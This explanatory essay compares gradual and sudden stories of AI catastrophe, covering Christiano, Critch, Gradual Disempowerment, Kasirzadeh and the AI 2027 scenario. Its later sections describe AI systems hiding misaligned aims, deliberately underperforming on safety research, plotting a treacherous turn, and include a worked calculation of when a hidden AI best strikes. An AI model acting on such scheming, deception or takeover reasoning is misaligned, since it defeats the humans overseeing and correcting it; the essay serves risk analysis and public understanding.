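# Gradual and sudden stories of AI catastrophe, and why they persuade differently

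## What are gradual and sudden AI failure stories, and what counts as persuading?

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe are often asked how, and they usually answer with a story. Most of these stories are either gradual or sudden. In a gradual story, humans lose control of their future through many small steps, none of which has to be decisive. In a sudden story, one AI system or a coordinated group of systems takes power from humans in a short, decisive episode.

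In one gradual story, companies hand one decision after another to AI systems because rivals that have already done so work faster and charge less. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from automated firms, and they need their citizens' goodwill a little less each year. In the end, people still vote and own shares, but their decisions no longer affect what the economy produces or whom it serves, and nobody can say which year they lost that influence.

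In a sudden story, a laboratory trains an AI system that outperforms its own researchers, and the system conceals that its aims differ from theirs. It copies itself onto computers that the laboratory does not control and spends some months earning money and breaking into military networks. Then, within a week, it disables everyone who could have switched it off.

People who tell these stories often say that audiences believe the gradual story but do not worry about it, and that the sudden story worries them even though they do not believe it.

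It is easy to find people saying that sudden stories fail to persuade. In the discussion under *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger behind Nintil wrote that an argument's premises have to be more plausible than its conclusion, and that nanotechnology and "foom" (an AI improving itself to enormous ability in a very short time) fail that test for many people, who "switch off". The newsletter Understanding AI ran an article headlined *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*.

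There is less support for the other half. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who forecasts AI progress, granted that humans could lose power without any AI explicitly seeking it, but found such paths "a lot less worrying" than the ones with power-seeking. Davidson argued that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power. Because this is a judgement about the risk, it is a poor example of someone believing a story and failing to react to it. Some listeners don't believe the gradual story either. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the best-known gradual account, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, in January 2026 that people often object that "we won't let it get to that point".

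These people were reporting conversations or their own reactions, and none of them measured how an audience responded. The contrast remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on readers.

### Basic terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems take power from humans, who cannot get it back. The word "takeover" fits the sudden story best, though some writers use it more broadly for any route by which misaligned systems end up making the important decisions.

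An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The second condition is important for gradual stories because many of them leave people alive. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023), a post that ranks scenarios by how embarrassing it would be to fail to prevent them, sets a narrower threshold of roughly 90% of the world's people dead. The gradual story above, in which voters merely stop mattering, would not meet that threshold.

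Takeoff is the period when AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as one in which abilities grow at a steady and manageable rate. Economic output might rise by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further, and people have time to notice problems and fix them. A fast takeoff leaves little or no such time. Many scenarios fall between the two. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from another of Davidson's forecasts, in which progress is fast but has no jumps, and people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability.

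A world is unipolar if one actor dominates and multipolar if there are many powerful actors and none dominates. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligent systems to expect, calls a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or fight.

### Three differences in one contrast

The two opening stories differ in speed, in how many powerful actors there are, and in whether anyone intends humans to lose control. Writers tend to present these differences together, but they can occur separately.

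Speed is ambiguous in these stories, because the technology can advance at one pace and humans can lose control at another. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, opened *What failure looks like* (2019) with the stereotype of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise, and contrasted it with two failures in a world where AI has spread widely. One is a slow "whimper". The other is a "bang", in which automated systems fail in a cascade during a war or some other emergency, so that a long build-up ends abruptly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk, but even in the accumulative case, small harms wear society down until some event triggers a collapse that may be quick. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace the idea of a slow ending to the philosopher Nick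 Bostrom, who in 2002 included among the existential risks a whimper in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's core values.

The number of actors in a story is independent of its speed. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the researcher Andrew Critch shows this with a table that crosses slow or fast takeoff with unipolar or multipolar outcomes. Critch wrote stories only for the multipolar column, so the unipolar entries below are ordinary examples of the type.

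| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | One developer's lead grows for years until nobody can contest it | Critch's "Production Web": competing companies automate until they no longer need people |
| **Fast takeoff** | One AI system outgrows its makers within weeks and seizes power | Critch's "flash war" and "flash economy" |

The "gradual versus sudden" distinction doesn't account for the bottom right-hand cell, the flash war, which is about as sudden as a catastrophe can be but involves no AI system seizing anything. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals, and each sets its system to answer a perceived attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. Critch also gives a version with humans in the loop, in which officers with public orders to retaliate receive a false alarm and carry out the orders.

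The flash economy is a stranger story because it unfolds bargain by bargain, like a gradual story, but almost as fast as a sudden one. A company releases software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build trading organisations that run without staff. There are five of these on day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company, and people are delighted because the organisations provide free goods, including houses. In the second year, self-reproducing factories begin to cover the surface of the Earth, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

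Critch asked readers to focus on processes that tend to end the same way whoever carries out the steps, such as competition to produce more, rather than on speed. Critch also thought runaway factories were more likely with many actors than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. *The polarity problem*, however, suggests that humans are less likely to lose their power in a multipolar world. Both positions could be right about different dangers, but they show that how the number of actors affects the risk is a separate open question, which a slow timetable does not settle.

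Stories of AI catastrophe also differ in who, if anyone, meant to kill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses this question to sort stories in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans into five categories. In its unintentional story, robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters, solar panels replace farmland because they pay better, and most of the remaining people starve. In the other four categories, the intent to kill lies with states, institutions, individuals or AI itself, and only the last of these matches the murderous machine of popular imagination.

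Under their rule, which follows the treatment of homicide in law, a catastrophe is intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and the killing spread. Oddly, this makes a war between two states that ends humanity intentional, although nobody intended that outcome. For the contrast between gradual and sudden stories, the relevant intention is the narrower one that humans lose control. An AI system has that intention in the typical sudden story, but no human or machine has it in the typical gradual one.

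If readers find the sudden story more frightening, the cause might be its speed, its single villain, or the malice. Comparing two typical stories cannot show which. That would require giving readers a fast story without a villain, such as the flash war, or a slow one with a schemer.

### Four things that "persuasive" can mean

The remark about audiences uses two yardsticks, belief and worry. There are at least four in play.

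Felt plausibility is how believable a story seems while someone is reading it. A change in stated probability is the difference between the chance of catastrophe a reader gives before the story and the chance they give afterwards. Alarm is how worried the reader is. Willingness to act is what the reader would then do or support, such as signing a petition, backing a law or changing jobs.

Suppose a reader, Anna, starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI leads to an existential catastrophe this century. She reads the gradual story and rates its believability 8 out of 10. Her estimate stays at 5% because she already had this sort of drift in mind. Her worry is 2 out of 10, and she does nothing because she can't think what she would ask anyone to do. A week later she reads the sudden story and rates its believability 3 out of 10. But it had never occurred to her that an AI system might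 hide its aims, so her estimate rises to 7%. Her worry is 7 out of 10, and she signs a petition for stricter testing of new models. If a survey asked Anna only which story was more believable, the gradual one would appear more persuasive, even though the sudden one had more effect on her estimate, her worry and her actions.

The probabilities people state also need careful interpretation. Insiders call their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. Someone who means extinction could fully accept a gradual story that leaves humans alive but powerless, and still have no reason to raise their p(doom).

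Alarm can lag behind belief even in people who have thought about the subject for years. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* quotes the writer Sam Harris, who was disturbed that he did not feel the emotion his beliefs about AI seemed to call for. Other writers expect worry to follow belief more or less automatically. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Noah C. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasoned that at least 22% should then worry "a lot or more". His inference is natural, but it depends on belief producing worry, and Harris's experience puts that in doubt.

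Whether a reader acts depends partly on other people. Critch and Tsimerman say they published their stories to build support for preventive measures, because large institutions need some public backing before they can take certain steps. They add that raising such a scenario can seem "fantastical or aberrant" even when everyone privately finds it sensible. A reader who is convinced and worried may therefore still keep quiet.

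### Why anyone writes scenarios

An abstract argument can leave out the steps that are hard to explain. "Firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that do not, so humans will lose control" sounds complete, but it doesn't explain how the first claim leads to the second. A scenario has to describe what happens in between, so it shows which steps the argument relies on.

The research group AI Impacts held a *Vignettes Workshop* in which participants wrote future histories, read one another's, criticized the implausible parts, then revised them and repeated the exercise. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists as its first purpose checking that abstract views about the future have plausible concrete instances, and it mentions both safe futures and extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the takeover scenario AI 2027, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for the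 workshop one year at a time, taking each finished year as given before starting the next. Kokotajlo's stated reason was that writing down a concrete example can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than one had thought.

Sceptics can use the same test. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, described one of its projects in Scientific American. The project started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team reasoned that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed.

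A scenario that survives such attacks is possible, but its likelihood is a separate question. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios first, then having people estimate their likelihood and damage, much as an insurance underwriter would. They want scenarios generated deliberately because analysts otherwise tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Christiano, after telling two stories in some detail, warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

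People also use scenarios to win support for a cause. The journalist Jasmine Sun, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, described scenario forecasting as a method for both "truth-seeking and advocacy". These aims can conflict, because a detail that makes a story more gripping also makes the whole story less likely to come true.

The workshop's announcement included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" among its sample criticisms. Duvenaud's listeners raise much the same objection to the gradual story, and the philosopher Petr Jedlička develops it at length in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have repeatedly changed the course of earlier technologies. The one-sentence argument about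 firms leaves out resistance, so a reader can agree with it without noticing that they have assumed there would be none.

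## How does a gradual story get from useful AI to catastrophe?

Anyone who tells a gradual story has to explain why people don't stop. In these stories, AI is useful at the start, most people get richer, and the harm comes slowly enough for somebody to notice it. Four accounts published between 2019 and 2025 offer quite different explanations.

### Measures that come apart from what people want

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that catastrophe comes about because people gradually lose the ability to tell whether things are going well. He begins by comparing two tasks that sound alike. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't use this kind of trial and error, because the friend has no quick way to tell whether the help was any good.

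Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, is trial and error on a vast scale, so it helps the campaign much more than the friend. Christiano expects people to cope by choosing a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for each thing they want and having AI systems improve it. The proxy works well at first. When police prevent burglaries, for example, the number of reported burglaries falls. But the number also falls when victims give up reporting them, and a system that tries enough ways of lowering it will eventually find ways to discourage reporting.

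The post applies this to one institution after another. Profit is supposed to show how well companies serve customers, but companies end up pursuing it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, and finally extorting and stealing. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints because both make citizens say they feel safer. Legislation only has to look effective, and eventually it looks so effective that voters can no longer see the problems it should have solved. Even when shareholders try to do some good with their profits, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect.

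People notice some of these problems and fix them by improving a measure or forbidding a trick, and for a while that is enough. As the economy grows more complicated, the repairs become too hard for people to make unaided. They hand the work to AI systems, and then someone has to choose a measure of how well the repairs are going.

Nobody stops the process because nobody can show that it is a disaster. Incomes are rising, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether AI systems with narrow aims are any worse than the shareholders and corrupt officials of the past. Much of the public feels that something has gone wrong, but its demands for reform are misdirected, and countries that do slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doesn't identify a point at which recovery becomes impossible, and thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have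 gone off the rails. In this version, humans survive and spread to other stars, but their present values are only one weak influence among many.

The second half of the post tells a story with a different mechanism and an abrupt end. Training tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If it happens to produce a system that seeks influence for its own sake, that system has good reason to score well, since developers give influence to systems that do, and so training keeps it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect it often is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals amounts to doing what its makers intended. But training changes a system little by little, and it might instil good behaviour before the system is clever enough to benefit from seeking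 influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

Influence-seekers are hard to get rid of once they exist. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well-meaning, influence-seekers benefit from seeming well-meaning. An inspector can catch an influence-seeker only by outthinking it. When AI systems can outthink humans, the inspector has to be an AI system too, and it may also seek influence.

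For a long time these systems gain influence by being useful. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears, and people learn to prevent failures of that size. If they prevent small failures well enough, they may never see a medium-sized one that might have provoked a serious response. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from being well placed after existing institutions collapse than from cooperating with them.

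The "bang" is then a cascade of failures during a war or some other emergency. It spreads because each failure puts more automated systems in conditions unlike any they trained on, and frightened people make it worse. The influence-seeking systems remain afterward and are too sophisticated to remove. In a quiet version, military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces don't carry it out.

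This half of the post is close to a sudden story, since AI systems take control in a short episode. But the systems need no common plan, and the takeover can happen only after years of ordinary adoption. People pass the point of no return before the disaster, on an unremarkable day when everything is working, because they have become too dependent on automation to recover.

### Companies that automate because their rivals have

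Competition plays a small part in Christiano's story, where it puts countries that slow down at a disadvantage. But it is the main cause of the catastrophe in the Production Web, Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The first version, 1a, begins with several companies selling "management assistants", software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that make little use of it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. One company adapts it to do engineering, including upgrading the software itself.

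The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mostly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group, called the production web, can operate without input from any outside company. Within a few years most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks with human managers are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on.

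By now even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Suing the companies is almost hopeless, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot close the well-defended facilities. The machines do not need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, and their activity gradually depletes all three until humans can no longer survive.

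Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, and identified its turning point, when the web changes from helpful to harmful. The change is so slow that the characters struggle to perceive it, and they act together too late. Critch and Russell compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and must then protect the trees. Their ending is more open than Critch's. At best, people shut the web down and go through decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, and at worst, they fight a war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

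Critch wrote several versions of the story to vary who does what, and everyone dies in 1b and 1c too. In 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In 1c, some banks automate and keep the web's business, and governments respond more actively, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries ask for less, attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find that it would mean civil war.

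Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that ends the same way whoever carries out the steps. It is robust because it tends to get back on course when someone interferes. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group arrives no matter who walks in front, and someone who stops to look in a shop window hurries to catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one of them away.

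In the Production Web, competition keeps automation going even when some companies resist it. A bank that refuses to automate loses customers to one that has, and a firm that keeps its managers loses orders to one that has replaced them. Somebody can profit by removing any human step that slows production, so starting with a different step changes only the order of events.

### An illustration of competitive pressure

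As an invented example, suppose that fully automated firms hold 5% of a market and firms that employ people hold the other 95%, a ratio of 1 to 19. Each year this ratio grows by a factor of 1.2, as it would if, for example, the automated firms' sales rose by 8% a year while the other firms' sales fell by 10%. After t years the ratio is 1.2^t ÷ 19. The two groups have equal shares when 1.2^t = 19, which gives t = ln 19 ÷ ln 1.2, or a little over 16 years.

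| Years from the start | Automated firms' share of the market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 16.1 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 93% |

In the first year, the share of the market run by machines rises by less than one percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. When machines run about half the market, their share is rising by more than four points a year. The market reaches that point through each manager's decisions about how to keep up with the competition, without anyone deciding that machines should run half of it.

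The same arithmetic helps explain why Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down particular companies would be enough. If a campaign persuaded half of the automated firms to go back to human staff at the outset, the share would start at 2.5% instead of 5%, and the halfway point would move from year 16 to year 20. A tax that reduced the yearly factor from 1.2 to 1.1 would, on its own, move it to year 31, and one that reduced the factor to 1 would stop the drift. These figures assume that the factor stays constant for decades, which rarely happens in real markets. For example, if some customers insisted on dealing with people, the automated share would level off below 100%.

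A country that imposed such a tax alone would face the problem described in version 1c. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) tells a similar story, in which international agreements to limit automation fail because any country that cheats can capture the markets of those that comply. People don't revolt, because several governments redistribute the gains and life at first improves. By the time the pattern is obvious, switching off the automated systems would cause immediate collapse.

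Humans may hand political power to AI partly out of affection and principle, as well as under competitive pressure. In the newer story by Critch and Tsimerman, robots are such patient friends that many people come to believe they deserve moral rights, and some jurisdictions grant those rights. Politicians all but promise to follow their AI advisers, and later AI systems run for office themselves. Critch and Tsimerman class the resulting deaths as unintentional. That label fits the starvation at the end better than an earlier episode in which some humans revolt and the machines kill them "as pests".

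### Institutions that served people because they needed them

The Production Web is mainly about companies that no longer need workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* asks what else people lose when nobody needs their work.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, and give two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. They argue that the second reason may well matter more, but is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's labour and thought.

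Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Firms produce coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want. This can begin before the technology is ready. A student who expects machines to take over accounting trains for something else, and an employer who expects the same stops training accountants, so there are fewer accountants even before machines can replace them. Owning shares may not protect people for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

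*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models another way in which the economy needs people. Workers' savings help pay for new machines, so an economy can be highly automated and still depend on its workers' money. "Automation breakaway" is the paper's name for the point at which automated production can finance its own expansion without those savings.

Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas and customs can spread without doing anyone any good, but those that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear along with them. That limit no longer applies if AI systems can create and pass on ideas among themselves, because a harmful idea then doesn't need healthy humans to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small and fairly harmless early example. In 2023 a volatile character calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations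 with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave rulers a reason to educate their people and extend political rights. It restrains even dictators, because police and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Taxes on AI companies could put many governments in the same position. Automated police would not refuse orders, and automated surveillance could help a government prevent protests.

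A working institution may not be able to make up for a failing one. If wages collapsed, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, just as its other reasons for looking after them were disappearing. Failure can also spread from one institution to the next. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and automated companies would have the same motive to defend automation, with more money to spend on it.

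People in this account could understand what was happening and still be unable to stop it. Workers who strike and soldiers who refuse orders have leverage only if their employer or army needs them.

In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but a shrinking part of the economy responds to their wishes. In the more severe case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as effectively irreversible and think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. They do not say when it becomes irreversible, and they list the tipping points among the questions for further research.

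### Harms that add up until something breaks

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions may keep working very well but no longer serve people, whereas in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* they break down.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which are single abrupt catastrophes usually caused by superintelligent AI, from accumulative risks, in which small harms wear society down. She compares accumulative risks to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major problem.

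Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER" scenario, is set in 2040 and is named after the initials of its harms. Manipulation (M) comes from AI assistants that adapt their propaganda to each person, and from so many convincing fakes that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible. Insecurity threats (I) include hackers who use household devices such as refrigerators to attack power grids, and small laboratories that use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Surveillance (S) becomes normal in democracies as well as dictatorships, people start to censor themselves, and trust (T) erodes. Economic destabilization (E) is severe. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Rights infringement (R) covers routine breaches of privacy and discriminatory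 profiling.

These harms make one another worse. Governments step up surveillance, citizens resist, and governments increase surveillance further. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left societies too divided and distrustful to restore order. Small errors in the AI systems that hospitals and communication networks use become large ones. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

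Each harm looks survivable, and Kasirzadeh thinks this is partly why the danger goes unnoticed. Experts on social harms and experts on existential risk work separately, so nobody is watching how the harms combine. Recovery becomes impossible beyond a threshold of fragility, but she leaves it to other research to find that threshold. Earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but she answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Jedlička objects that feedback only makes matters worse in both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, although Kasirzadeh's does allow for temporary recoveries during the decline.

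### What each account needs, and how it ends

| Account | What drives it | Does it need misaligned AI? | When recovery becomes impossible | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | AI systems improve measures that no longer track what people want | Yes | At no identifiable point | Humans survive with little influence |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | AI systems seek influence | Yes | When society could not survive a joint failure of its automated systems | Sudden breakdown, after which the AI systems keep control |
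| The Production Web (Critch) | Companies compete to produce more | Partly | When people depend on companies they cannot shut down | Extinction |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Competition, and institutions' shrinking need for people | No | Not specified | Powerlessness, possibly extinction |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Social harms reinforce one another | No | When a shock hits a society that is already too fragile | Collapse of civilisation, possibly irreversible |

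We can check the third column by asking which stories would still work if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Part II of Christiano's post would not happen, and neither would most of Part I, because a police chief who wanted less crime would get less crime. Christiano presents both parts as what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems behave this way. Kasirzadeh's scenario would still be possible, since a thief or a repressive government can do plenty of harm with an obedient machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* would still work too. An employer can replace staff with an obedient AI system at least as easily as with a disobedient one, and Kulveit and colleagues say outright that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. Their account comes closest to needing only competition, though it also relies on people liking AI companions and governments liking control.

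The Production Web is harder to classify. Its companies pursue opaque aims that training has derived from successful business practices, so they are misaligned in that respect. If their systems were obedient, a board could order its company to leave the farmland alone, but the company would then lose business to competitors whose boards gave no such order. The same pressure led companies to replace their workers. This pressure may not continue until the oxygen runs out, because board members would die too and so would have a very strong reason to agree on a limit. Competition could plausibly lead to human irrelevance, but extinction would also require either that the companies no longer answer to anyone or that people cannot agree on a limit even when their lives depend on it.

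Permanence is hard to establish in all of these accounts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Christiano's Part II and the Production Web meet the second condition with a physical obstacle, either AI systems that nobody can remove or factories that nobody can close. Part I and *Gradual Disempowerment* have no such obstacle. They describe ways of regaining control that get weaker every year, and a reader can accept that description and still think people would recover.

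## How does a sudden story get from a capable AI to a takeover?

Gradual stories have trouble showing that people could never recover. Sudden stories can explain this because the AI works to prevent recovery, but they also have to explain how it became so strong when its makers could once have switched it off.

Most sudden stories get from a capable AI to a takeover in four steps. Training gives an AI system aims that its makers did not intend and do not notice. While the system is weak, it behaves well, because otherwise its makers would retrain it or shut it down. It then gains abilities or access, either by improving itself or because people trust it with more. Finally, it moves against humans once they could no longer stop it.

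Two terms for parts of this sequence come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom was pointing out a flaw in the natural safety plan of keeping an AI system in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well for long enough. A system with harmful aims would also behave well there in order to get out. A decisive strategic advantage, which would allow the attack to succeed, is a lead in technology or anything else that is large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

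A misaligned system would also have to choose when to strike. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a strike would have a 60% chance of success today, 90% in a year, and 99% in two years or later, and that each year there is a 5% chance that people discover the system's aims or replace it. Waiting one year gives it a 0.95 × 90% = 86% chance of success, waiting two years gives 89%, and waiting three gives 85%, so it does best to wait two years. If the yearly risk of discovery or replacement were 40%, waiting even one year would cut its chances from 60% to 54%, and it would do better to strike immediately. A well-hidden system therefore has reason to be patient, which is why the strike in these stories can come long after humans have lost.

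### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario that begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, nearly everyone dies in 2030.

The villain is Agent-4, some 300,000 copies of an AI system working together as one organisation. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, built it and uses each generation of AI to build the next one faster. In early 2026, OpenBrain's progress on algorithms is 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-3 takes over the programming in March 2027 and raises progress to four times the pace without AI. By September, Agent-4 has raised it to about 50 times that pace, so the company makes a year's progress every week. China has stolen an earlier model, and its leading company is only two months behind.

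Agent-4's aims come from its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and rewards honesty only where someone can check it. Agent-4 comes to treat its makers' rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. It quietly sabotages the research that might expose it and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

The company more or less catches Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing that research badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the New York Times in October 2027. Because the evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

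That vote is the turning point. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the favourite adviser of senators, generals and cabinet members, and the narrator calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028, American and Chinese AI systems persuade their armies that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries set up zones where robots build factories that build more robots. In 2029 the two misaligned systems strike a bargain, which their countries celebrate as a treaty, to replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 waits until the robots can manage without people, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

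Agent-4 never tries to escape from the company, although many people expect a misaligned AI to try that first. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained the choice in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. A few leading companies own most of the chips, so a system that escaped would soon fall behind those that stayed. It might also get caught, which would turn people against it. A system that stays and seems trustworthy can gain control of its company and then its government, because people in both will come to rely on its advice. Lifland thought escape made the most sense for a system that could not shape its successor and so had little to lose.

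Lifland was less sure about the wait until 2030. He told AXRP that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing, but that the AI would lose little by waiting and would want to be certain it could survive without humans. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at below 50%, since keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. The story's claim that humans lose control therefore does not depend on the AI killing them.

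The takeover depends on several earlier steps. Automating AI research has to produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, within about a year. AI 2027 gives this as roughly a median guess but says the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Agent-4 also has to give its successor the aims it wants, which its human makers failed to do with Agent-4. Lifland expected it to succeed mainly because it could put perhaps a thousand times more thought into the problem.

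The story also depends on AI systems reasoning in a form that humans cannot read. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 think in long lists of numbers, called "neuralese". The authors concede that if the systems still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would spot misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

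The sudden story doesn't depend heavily on superhuman persuasion. *AI 2027* notes that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe the AI is safe.

AI 2027 presents its plot as one of many possible futures and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". Its writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and took comments from more than 100 readers. They tried to choose the likeliest option on the large questions, but then had to fill in details they knew to be unlikely. Lifland recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goals they gave it.

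Lifland pointed out that a story can mislead even when its writer chooses the most likely event at each point. An upheaval with a 3% chance each month would never appear in such a story, yet it has about a two-thirds chance of happening within three years.

Lifland told AXRP that a second purpose of the scenario was to reach people. He said a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that more people read it to the end. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thought this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

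In the other ending, which starts from the same committee meeting, the company slows down a little, switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI, though with a good deal of luck. The team tried to write a hopeful version in which solving the problem took more than a few months' delay, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

### What the AI 2027 authors have changed

The story keeps its original dates, but its authors have added notes. In one from November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI as generally capable as humans, and that their median dates, which they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late, were somewhat later.

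Those medians have since moved in both directions. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for such AI was 2028 at publication and later slipped to 2030. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the authors' group, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo brought forward his forecast for a different milestone, the "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

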